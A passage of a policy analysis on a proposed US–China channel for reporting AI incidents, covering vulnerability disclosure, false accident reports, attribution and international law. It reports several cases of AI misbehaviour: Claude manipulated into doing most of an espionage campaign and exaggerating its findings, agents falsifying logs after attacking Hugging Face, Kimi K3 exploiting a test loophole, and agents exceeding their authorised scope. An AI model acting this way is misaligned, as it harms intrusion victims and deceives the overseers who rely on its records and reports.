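There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence benefits from reported flaws, but much of it concerns other collection systems. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the MSS, which runs a separate database, was probably delaying the release of serious flaws so that hackers could use them first. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, the company also found that the MSS had altered details of past disclosures. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats from i-Soon,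 a Chinese cybersecurity firm, that mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the chats, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for that ministry.

There is less evidence about the 2021 rule itself. Microsoft saw hacking groups based in China use more previously unknown flaws in the following year and thought the rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also found that 48 of the 103 companies on the industry ministry's membership lists contribute to the MSS database. They estimate that the database's 151 partner companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, but they calculated this from the conditions of membership and could not count the actual reports.

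The most suggestive finding concerns industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations. CNCERT's public database listed a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the industry ministry had been telling manufacturers about flaws, the manufacturers would have repaired them and CNCERT would have published the details. At least one foreign company said it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry but received no reports from other researchers in return.

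*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US congressional commission USCC, goes further and asserts that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Together, the evidence makes it very likely that the MSS sees many such reports and uses some, but it doesn't connect any particular attack to a report filed under the 2021 rule. The rule may also help defenders. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry's platform probably helps Chinese security companies detect attacks that use the reported flaws, even before a fix exists.

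In the hospital case, then, Washington should expect any flaw it describes to reach Chinese intelligence. The hospital group runs a network, so it would probably have to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, even if the Chinese desk had promised to keep the notice confidential. The rule could also make Chinese notices less useful, because it bans disclosing details of a flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Unless Beijing exempted the channel, a Chinese company whose agent had broken into an American hospital might not be allowed to explain how the agent got in.

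Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told The Record that any government that collects unpatched flaws creates a target for its adversaries. The channel's archive would be a similar target, so both desks should delete technical details once they no longer need them.

Beijing also has reasons to be careful about what its notices reveal. American agencies keep some security flaws secret for their own hacking. CISA would need to see notices about American networks, and it issues public warnings jointly with the NSA.

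### The dispute over copied models

One of those joint warnings, issued on 8 September 2026, was NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and hid their requests behind resellers known as "transfer stations". They also list the models each company allegedly used. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

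Some American companies had made similar complaints before. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also said China was still willing to discuss AI with the United States. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale”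 AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commercial activity.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate but object to its scale and to the unauthorised access. The ministry defended the technique, and Xinhua's account of its reply does not mention the resellers.

A one-page notice would be almost useless for distillation, which requires enormous numbers of answers from a model. But it could help a company choose which model to question, for example by revealing to Chinese developers that a particular American agent was unusually good at breaking into networks. A rival that is close behind can make good use of such a hint. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe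 it can catch up.

The advisory also shows how hard it is to issue a convincing warning without revealing how the sender detected the problem. The agencies advised American companies to compare each account's use with its subscription, and to look for new accounts that immediately used as much as they could. Chinese companies could read the same advice and spread their requests over more accounts. Even so, Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory "provided no evidence". More detail might have persuaded neutral readers, but it could also have shown the Chinese companies which accounts had exposed them.

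### Transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals could both save money by building fewer weapons, but they seldom agree to do so. Each would have to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other was not cheating, and that information could also help it win a war. They can therefore agree only if the transparency needed to detect cheating is no more than each side can safely allow. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections that could confirm disarmament could also expose the country to attack.

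An incident channel has an easier task in one respect, because it does not limit anyone's weapons. The hospital can check the most important part of the notice by blocking the two addresses and seeing whether the logins stop. This check requires only a few facts, which the company can share fairly safely.

The trade-off becomes much harder if Beijing wants proof that nobody ordered the intrusion. Convincing evidence might include the agent's instructions, its complete logs and interviews with the company's staff, which is close to what a weapons inspector would demand.

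### What the safeguards cost

Splitting the notice into a short first alert and a later technical report lets the sender withhold the method until someone has repaired the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between report and repair in 2018–2019. During that time, other hospitals with the same software would remain exposed and might not know what to look for. The sender also has less reason to write the technical report once the emergency is over, so the form should include a due date for it.

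Fixed fields discourage officials from adding unnecessary details, but they also make a blank more noticeable. If Washington normally filled in the containment field and one day left it empty, Beijing would wonder what had gone wrong. Each field should therefore accept "unknown or withheld" as a single answer, although the receiver then can't tell whether the sender lacks the information or is keeping it secret. A form designed for network intrusions will fit other incidents badly, such as a group using a chatbot to develop a biological virus, so a short line of free text would help.

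Describing effects rather than methods works well when the agent uses stolen passwords, because the hospital can change them without knowing how the agent got them. It works badly when the agent uses an unknown software flaw, because the agent can return from a new address as soon as the hospital blocks the old one. Washington could instead tell the software's maker, whose repair would reach all users, including Chinese hospitals. But a maker that does business in China would have to report the flaw to China's industry ministry within 48 hours. If the repair took longer than that, the ministry would learn of the flaw before a fix existed.

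Reviewing a notice before it is sent could catch a fact that exposes an intelligence source or an unreleased model. The review would need people from the company, CAISI and the intelligence agencies, and assembling them at night could easily take longer than everything else the American side has to do. The reviewers could instead approve standard wording for the first alert in advance and save the full review for the technical report. The alert would then be vaguer, because wording that is safe for every incident will not describe any of them very precisely.

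A narrow duty to answer questions would be better than no duty. If neither side had to answer, spies would gain less by asking, but a hospital that finds the agent coming from a third address needs an answer. Each office could be required to say whether the agent is still active, which addresses it is using and what has stopped it elsewhere, and be free to decline all other questions. Chinese officials would still sometimes read a refusal as concealment, even when the company was protecting an ordinary trade secret.

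The two governments could also promise to use notices only for defence, but neither could check what the other's intelligence services did with them, and China's experience with software flaws suggests that those services would read them anyway. A promise about visible uses is more valuable. Washington could agree not to cite a Chinese notice in sanctions, export controls or a public accusation, and Beijing would know if it did. But US officials who learned from a notice that a Chinese company had obtained banned chips would then have to find the evidence again elsewhere, and Congress might well object to that.

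None of these safeguards would keep an unrepaired flaw from Chinese intelligence once Washington had described it in a notice. American officials should therefore describe such a flaw only when an agent is using it against an essential service and blocking addresses has failed. They would also have to warn operators of similar systems in the United States at the same time, on the assumption that Chinese hackers would soon try to exploit it.

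## False accident reports and escape from blame

Suppose the break-in at the Chengdu hospital group was deliberate, not a mistake by the American company. A hacking unit of the US government used an AI agent to copy the medical records of senior officials treated there. The State Department then sent Beijing the same notice as in the honest case, with the same two server addresses and the same advice about passwords. Everything the notice said about the hospital's computers would be true, but its opening statement that the agent was acting without its operator's permission would be a lie.

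A false accident report is a notice that presents a deliberate act as a malfunction. Either government could send one. The receiving engineers could confirm that the addresses in the notice are correct and still not know whether to believe the rest.

### Why a government would lie

One aim of a false accident report is to delay a response. If a hacking unit has disabled a port's computers just before a naval blockade, the attacker may need the other side to hesitate only until the ships are in position, so it hardly matters if the report is exposed as false later that week.

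Using a false report to confuse attribution takes longer, but the report can be less convincing. Beijing doesn't have to believe it, as long as it leaves enough doubt for ministers and friendly governments to disagree about what to do. An attacker who wants to escape blame has a harder task, because its story has to hold up under years of questions. The victim may already know which country the agent came from, and the attacker hopes to seem careless instead of hostile, so that it faces a demand for compensation rather than sanctions or retaliation.

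A government that files a false accident report also admits where the agent came from, which it could avoid with a plain denial. Governments accused of hacking have usually admitted nothing, as Russia did in 2016. In April 2025 a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about an American media story. The story said Chinese officials had indicated, at a meeting the previous December, that China was behind cyberattacks on US infrastructure because of American military support for Taiwan. The spokesman called the story "complete disinformation", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). An attacker that expects to stay hidden therefore has little reason to use the channel. A false report becomes tempting later, when the evidence already points to the attacker's territory and a denial would convince nobody.

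At that point the government could also blame someone else. It might report that the agent belonged to a private company, that criminals had stolen the model, or that somebody in a third country had downloaded it. The first claim is especially hard to disprove because governments and technology firms can be close without one giving the other orders. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reported that American agencies, in their September warning about copied models, said Chinese firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is well short of an order, so a government that had directed an attack could admit that it knew something about the company's work but deny having ordered the attack.

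### How investigators assign responsibility

Investigators usually start with the machines. Server addresses and login records may lead them to a hosting company and then to a customer. To identify the people behind the account, they compare the tools, working hours and rented servers with those from earlier attacks. They then have to work out who gave the orders, which often depends on who stood to gain from attacking those targets, or on intercepted messages that no intelligence agency wants to publish. The conclusions get less certain at each step. A government that files a false accident report admits what is easier to prove and denies that it ordered the attack.

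AI agents make it harder to establish what was ordered. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope. For example, an intelligence officer might tell an agent to find out all it can about a hospital's patients and set few limits. If the agent breaks into the hospital's systems, the officer did not order the intrusion but can't have been very surprised by it. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that existing cyber norms and confidence-building measures assume that a human intended the action. That assumption fits cases like the officer's badly.

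Even an attempt to hide evidence is less incriminating than it used to be. A human intruder who alters logs probably knows he is doing wrong. But the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, although nobody had told them to attack that company.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented deliberate case is a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude, Anthropic's own model, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

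The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a security flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the attack. People also had to authorise the use of stolen credentials and decide which data to take.

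Approvals like those could expose a false accident report, because an escaped agent does not wait for human approval. If the logs from the hospital intrusion showed an officer approving the use of staff passwords, they would disprove Washington's story. A government that wanted to be able to blame an escape could run the operation without approvals, but it would then depend on an agent that nobody was checking. That would be risky because Claude often exaggerated its findings during the campaign and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work.

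The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The servers and methods overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and the targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

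Some of these clues would disappear if agents worked without supervision, since software can run through weekends. The hackers also relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, which are less distinctive than custom-made ones because anyone can download them.

Beijing rejected the claim on 14 November, the day after it became public. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless, and said that China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He did not say the incident was an accident or blame a private company. The case is therefore an ordinary denial, and gives no direct evidence of how often a government would send a false accident report.

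Outside experts mostly criticised what Anthropic had left out. Its report contained no indicators of compromise, which *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes as hard evidence that other defenders can use to check for the same attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing defences could detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know how often the hackers had to intervene and where the model had produced false information. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with firms and laboratories.

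Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that the hackers used a closely monitored American model, since a Chinese state group could have quietly built its own system. She suspected that they wanted Washington to notice. Someone impersonating a Chinese group would also have reason to choose such a model, although Saade did not suggest this, and office hours are easy to fake. The overlap with earlier operations makes Anthropic's conclusion plausible, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust, as Beijing would if Washington told it that an intrusion was an accident.

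The campaign also exposes a flaw in Bessent's November wording, which covers incidents involving a nation's own models. Because Claude is an American model, a literal reading could have required Washington to notify Beijing of the campaign during the ten days Anthropic spent mapping it, which would have warned the suspected attacker. The rules should let a government withhold a notice when it has good reason to think the recipient is responsible.

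### What a costless message can prove

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that a receiver can still learn something from cheap talk when the sender has different interests, but learns less as their interests diverge.

In their standard example, the truth about an incident lies anywhere from 0, a pure accident, to 1, a planned attack, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants a response that matches the truth, the sender always wants one that is milder by a fixed amount, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. If the fixed amount is 0.1, the most informative system they can sustain has two messages, "minor" for everything up to 0.7 and "serious" for the rest. If it is 0.25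 or more, the receiver can learn nothing from the sender's messages.

Notices are only partly cheap talk, because the hospital can test the server addresses and admitting a failure is embarrassing. The claim that nobody intended the intrusion comes closest to cheap talk, because an attacker loses little by adding it to the notice and the hospital has no way to test it.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much such a claim is worth. The figures here are invented. Suppose Beijing thinks an unexplained intrusion is as likely to be an accident as an attack. It expects a notice after 80 per cent of accidents, and also after 60 per cent of attacks, because attackers lie. After a notice arrives, the chance of an accident is:

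(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

Among 100 accidents and 100 attacks, Beijing would receive 140 accident notices, 80 of them honest and 60 false. A notice would therefore raise its belief that an incident was an accident from 50 to only 57 per cent. If false notices followed just 10 per cent of attacks, 80 of 90 notices would be honest and the figure would be 89 per cent. The whole gain comes from fewer false notices, since the number of honest ones is the same in both cases.

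The timing of a notice can help even if attackers lie as often as before. The next table divides the same 200 cases by when the notice arrives.

| What Beijing receives | Out of 100 accidents | Out of 100 attacks | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice before it has detected the intrusion | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| A notice after it has accused Washington | 40 | 55 | 42% |
| No notice | 20 | 40 | 33% |

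An early notice is stronger evidence of an accident than a late one because an attacker who sent it would give up access to the network. The hospital would change its passwords, block the addresses and start searching its logs, shutting out a spy who might have stayed for another year. An honest company wants the hospital to do all this. After an accusation, the spy's access is probably lost anyway, and an accident story might help. In the example, a late notice leaves Beijing more suspicious than it was at the start but less suspicious than if no notice had come, so a guilty government has a reason to send one.

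A notice is early if it arrives before the victim discovers the incident, however long the sender took to send it. OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which made its email a poor warning but still fairly good evidence of an accident, because apparently nobody in Australia had spotted the intrusion. The company's message to Hugging Face falls between the rows of the table, since the victim had announced the attack but did not know whose agent was responsible. The United States could not have given early notice of the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the Chinese government knew about the explosion at once.

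The result also depends heavily on what Beijing believed beforehand. If it put the chance of an accident at only 10 per cent during a tense week, an early notice would raise that to 47 per cent, and a late one would lower it to about 7 per cent.

Recent evidence supports both possibilities. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Frontier Security, an American firm, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its closed test environment. It also cites a DeepSeek paper warning that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. Washington should therefore expect some Chinese accident reports to be true. But governments will also use agents deliberately. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt them in ways that "scale network defense and disruption".

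A patient attacker could learn to exploit the trust that early notices earn by copying the hospital's records first and sending the notice as soon as it had finished, giving up access it no longer needed. If 30 of the 100 attacks ended this way instead of 5, an early notice would raise Beijing's belief to only 57 per cent. Operations that depend on staying hidden for years would be harder to disguise this way, because the notice would end them.

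The attacker could also spend two years sending prompt, accurate notices about small failures and then send a false one about something important. Its good record would come entirely from cases where it had no reason to lie. Beijing should give that record some weight, but less when the latest reported accident is unusually useful to the sender.

### What the law excuses

An accident is a weaker defence in international law than in politics. The main statement of the rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of these articles without turning them into a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches one of its international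 obligations.

The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that intent to harm is not a general requirement for state responsibility. It matters only where the particular obligation includes it, as the ban on genocide does. If an American hacking unit's agent went beyond its orders and shut down the hospital, Washington could not avoid responsibility merely by showing that nobody wanted the shutdown. But Beijing would still have to identify the obligation that the intrusion breached, and governments disagree about which rules apply to computer networks.

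Force majeure excuses a state only if an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to comply. A storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace may qualify. An injury caused by neglect does not, even if it was unintended. In 1906 a bullet from a French warship's rifle practice killed an American officer as his ship entered the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United States accepted that it was an accident but still obtained compensation, because the French officers had not taken proper precautions. After the Hugging Face attack, a government would also struggle to argue that nobody could foresee an agent escaping from a hacking test.

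International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) notes that states accused of wrongdoing have often pleaded misunderstanding, misidentification or operational error. It adds that AI can make it difficult or impossible to determine what the accused state knew or intended. Lawyers therefore have good reason to focus on what the state did and whether it took enough care.

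#### Blaming a company

A state can sometimes shift responsibility by blaming a company, but not by pleading error. A private firm's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the firm was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. But the state can still be responsible for its own inaction. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did nothing to warn others. A government that learned from a company about a dangerous AI agent in a foreign hospital and failed to warn anyone could be responsible on similar grounds.

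States may also have a duty of due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries from activities under their control. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) illustrates this duty with the Alabama case. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which raided Union ships for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States wanted a standard proportionate to the danger, and the tribunal that heard the case leaned towards the American view. It also said a neutral country had to amend its laws if they were inadequate.

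That precedent is now awkward for Washington because no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, as Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin note in a commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"). After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted a similar criticism, acknowledging that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. Governments still disagree about how far the duty of due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace.

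A successful accident story would therefore change the accusation from aggression to poor supervision. An attacker would gain a lot from that change. An honest government, however, has a reason to hesitate before sending a notice, because the notice could become evidence that it supervised its companies badly.

#### Warning without admitting fault

The 2001 articles on transboundary harm deal with part of this problem. Article 17 requires the state where an emergency begins to notify the states likely to be affected without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to give them all the relevant information available. The commentary adds that these measures do not affect any claims of liability, so a government can warn others and still contest fault later.

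However, the articles do not clearly cover the hospital, because they apply only to activities that may cause significant harm across borders through their "physical consequences". An agent that opened the gates of a dam might qualify, but copied passwords and a broken booking system probably would not. Pemmaraju (2023) recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only took note of these articles as well. Washington and Beijing would have to write the same duty into their own agreement.

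The International Law Commission recounts a 1946 dispute over repeated excuses. Yugoslav air defences twice attacked American military planes that had entered the country's airspace. Washington said the crews were escaping extreme danger. Yugoslavia replied that the violations were too frequent to be unintentional. Marshal Tito then forbade his forces to fire on unauthorised aircraft, on the understanding that the United States would take steps to prevent such flights. He could make the next incident less dangerous without accepting the American explanation. Beijing could respond to a doubtful AI notice in the same way, by holding off on retaliation while demanding tighter controls on hacking tests.

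### Testing the safeguards

The ratings below are judgements about how well five possible safeguards would work against each aim.

| Safeguard | Delay | Confused attribution | Escape from blame | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice settles neither fault nor liability | No help | Little help | Strong in law, weaker in politics | Publicise its own promptness |
| Containment that the victim can observe | Some help | Little help | Little help | Keep a second, hidden way in |
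| Preserved logs | No help | Some help | Strong if the logs are genuine | Prepare false records before the attack |
| Later technical review | No help | Some help, after weeks | Some help | Refuse access on security grounds |
| Freedom to respond meanwhile | Strong | No help | No help | Rely on the victim's caution |

The clause on fault could be one sentence: "Sending or acknowledging a notice does not decide who caused an incident, whether anyone intended it or who owes compensation." It should mention acknowledgement because a Chinese duty officer might otherwise hesitate to confirm receipt, fearing that this would seem to accept the American account. The clause would not stop Washington from telling reporters that it had warned Beijing within the hour, which is most of the political benefit an attacker would want from the notice.

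The ban on attribution that Karson and Koh propose would favour a sender that lied if it let Washington call the intrusion an accident but did not let Beijing dispute that claim. The form should therefore label any statement about intent as the sender's account, and the receiver should be able to reply that it does not accept that account.

Containment would do the most to discourage false notices. Washington could be required to stop all traffic from servers the company controls within an hour and to list every account and program the agent had created on the hospital's systems. The hospital could then watch the logins stop and remove what the agent had left behind. A spy who sent a false notice would have to give up the operation. If this deterred enough attackers from lying, the share of attacks followed by false notices might fall from the 60 per cent in the example towards 10.

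The rule has less effect on an attacker who already has the records, or who has another way in and leaves it off the list. It could also make an honest company look guilty. In the model notice, for example, the company has not yet stopped every copy of the agent. Beijing should ask about continued activity, but that activity doesn't prove that Washington is lying.

Logs can help show intent because they may contain the agent's instructions and any human approvals. To make later tampering detectable, the company could run the logs through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. Washington would send the string with its first notice and keep the logs private. If reviewers saw the logs a month later, they could repeat the calculation and compare the strings to confirm that nobody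 had changed the logs since the notice.

The string would not show whether the logs were already misleading when the company saved them. An intelligence agency could write false instructions before the operation began, and an agent might falsify its own records. Reviewers would need to compare the company's copy with records from the hospital and from any hosting company the agent used. They may find that nobody kept the right data. Lee and Hedlin say that leading AI companies in both countries do not provide the information an incident channel would need, although China's CAC recently required models to be traceable.

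A later review could borrow from Article 19 of the transboundary harm articles. Under that article, if two governments can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand a fact-finding commission. Each appoints one member, and those two choose a chair from another country. Such commissions can usually hear witnesses and visit sites, and the governments must consider the report in good faith. Six months is too long for an AI incident because staff leave and companies delete data, so a limit of 30 days would be better.

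Reviewers could compare the agent's instructions with what it did and look for human approvals, but they probably could not establish whether an official gave a spoken order or whether the hospital's records later reached an intelligence agency. Both governments would also resist opening their laboratories to a rival's experts. A neutral team with access to selected logs is more realistic, though it would have to trust whoever selected them. Staffing would also be difficult. According to Lee and Hedlin, CAISI has an annual budget of only $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

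None of this would happen in time to deal with an attacker who only wants delay. The agreement should therefore state that a notice creates no waiting period. The hospital could disconnect its computers at once, and Beijing could raise its alert level, summon the American ambassador and prepare sanctions while it investigated. If a measure would otherwise break international law, the International Law Commission also requires it to target the responsible state, be proportionate, and be temporary or reversible.

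An honest sender can benefit from a notice even if Beijing remains free to respond as it likes. The sender mainly hopes that the hospital will block the agent and that Beijing will look at the evidence before doing anything irreversible. Chinese leaders could take defensive steps immediately and wait longer before launching an attack of their own. They should not promise a fixed pause, because an attacker who knew that Beijing would wait six hours after every notice could plan to finish the port operation within that time.

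## Whether the channel is worth having with an insincere counterpart

Suppose a Chinese AI agent breaks into a hospital group in Ohio and Beijing sends no notice. A week later Washington announces an arms sale to Taiwan, and Beijing suspends the channel. American officials might well conclude that they had wasted their time setting it up.

An insincere counterpart is a government that joins the channel but sends, withholds or shapes notices for its own advantage. It would deprive the other side of the most obvious benefit, a true warning from abroad. Other benefits would remain, and the channel is worth having if they outweigh the harm from false notices and leaked information.

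### Silence, selective reporting and suspension

If Beijing never sends a notice, the Ohio hospital is no worse protected than it was before the channel existed. The harm comes from American officials misreading the silence. Once they expect a notice after most accidents, they will take a missing one as evidence of an attack. In the invented Bayes example, a missing notice lowered the probability of an accident from 50 to 33 per cent. But that inference is sound only if the other government normally reports its accidents. If Chinese officials had orders not to use the channel because of Taiwan, their silence would not help determine whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.

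Officials in Beijing may also not know about the intrusion. Lee and Hedlin point out that China has no central AI safety body like CAISI and splits supervision of the industry among the CAC, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and others. A company could report an escaped agent to one of them without the office that runs the channel finding out. Asia Society describes a similar problem in Washington, where no single institution is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or talking with Beijing about risk.

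Selective reporting is harder to spot because every notice may be true. Beijing might report six small failures at private companies and conceal a serious one at a military laboratory. American officials who treated the six notices as a fair sample would overestimate the safety of Chinese laboratories and the candour of the Chinese government. Officials could reduce this error by listing the Chinese incidents that outside researchers discover and checking how many Beijing had reported.

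Suspension does the most harm when it coincides with a crisis. Freeman and McFarland recall that in 2014 China pulled out of a US–China working group on cybersecurity after American prosecutors indicted hackers with alleged ties to the PLA. A dispute about hacking thus deprived the two governments of their forum for discussing it. China could suspend an AI channel in the same way if Washington imposed sanctions on the companies it accuses of copying American models.

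China will have other occasions to suspend the channel in protest. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over November's chip restrictions. Suspending an AI channel would hurt China less than banning mineral exports, which reduces Chinese companies' sales.

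### What does not depend on the other side's honesty

Washington can explain an American accident even to a government that never reports its own. In the Chengdu case, the hospital's engineers could block the two server addresses even if their own government's notices were dishonest. A notice also gives a government a way to try to show that an accident is not an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote in November that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway".

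A notice helps only if somebody reads it and believes part of it. The defensive advice needs very little trust, but a government that would lie about its own accidents will probably suspect that Washington is lying when it says nobody ordered the intrusion. Chinese leaders might also believe the American account in private but reject it in public, since an accusation is useful in a negotiation. Even then the notice would do some good, because leaders who think an intrusion was an accident have less reason to retaliate.

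The channel also produces a dated record. Suppose Washington asks on 3 March whether an agent using a certain server is Chinese, and Beijing replies that it is not. If a Chinese company admits in June that the agent was its own, the Americans can show that the March answer was false, but not whether the officials who wrote it knew it was false.

A record is of little use if the other government can veto its release, as became clear in the argument over the 2016 messages to Moscow. The AI agreement could let each government publish its own messages after removing technical details, but officials would then write with future readers in mind and might leave out the most embarrassing facts.

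A known contact saves time, and the office at the other end may pass on a useful warning even when its government is hostile. But having a contact does not guarantee an answer. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. Freeman and McFarland report that the crew acknowledged the American radio messages asking for the drone's return, which at least confirmed that the messages had arrived, but then ignored them.

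Finally, a promise to notify Beijing puts pressure on Washington to learn about incidents at home. Lee and Hedlin note that two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports, but it is not a regulator and cannot make reporting mandatory. Officials who want a reporting law could argue that the United States cannot keep its promise to China without one. This benefit doesn't depend on Beijing sending honest notices. It may be small, since Australia began planning a reporting law after a breach, without any such channel. The channel could even reduce the pressure for a law if politicians cited it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

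### A rough test of value

A simple calculation shows how these benefits and costs fit together. Let *q* be the chance that an incoming notice is true, *B* the benefit of a true notice and *D* the damage from believing a false one. *L* is the cost of the information that leaks through the channel, and *U* is the value of a government's own outgoing notices. The channel is worth having when:

*qB* + *U* > *L* + (1 − *q*)*D*

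Rearranging gives the lowest acceptable chance that a notice is true:

*q* > (*L* + *D* − *U*) ÷ (*B* + *D*)

The units are arbitrary, and all the figures below are invented.

| Case | *B* | *D* | *L* | *U* | Worth having if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington believes what it reads, and its own notices have no value | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 64% |
| Washington checks notices, so a lie does less damage | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
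| Washington also gains from its own notices | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0% |

In the first case, nearly two in three notices have to be true. The notices in the earlier Bayes example would fall short, because only 57 per cent were honest. They would easily meet the threshold in the second case, where the only change is that officials check the contents and keep their freedom to respond. Checking may also raise *q*, since a government has less reason to send a lie that is unlikely to work. In the third case, the channel has zero net value if every notice received is false, and a single true one would make it a net gain.

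Washington partly controls the two things that matter most. It can decide how carefully to check the notices it receives, and it can write notices that a suspicious reader would find useful.

The calculation assumes that Beijing sends notices. If it sends none, *q* drops out, and the channel is worth having if Washington gains more from its own notices (*U*) than it loses in leaks (*L*). That comparison still omits the risk of misreading the silence. The calculation also misses selective reporting, because a counterpart that sends only true notices gets a perfect *q* however much it hides.

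*U* should also include only what the channel adds. Without it, American officials could still call the Chinese embassy, email CNCERT or make a public announcement. If any of these would reach the hospital almost as fast, a *U* of 6 is too high.

The averages also don't show the effect of suspension. Suppose ten true notices would arrive over several years, eight worth 5 each on quiet days and two worth 30 each during a political dispute. Their average value is 10, as in the table. If Beijing suspends the channel during the dispute, Washington receives eight of the ten notices but loses 60 per cent of the benefit. The average value of the notices it receives falls to 5, which raises the break-even point in the second case from 40 to 60 per cent.

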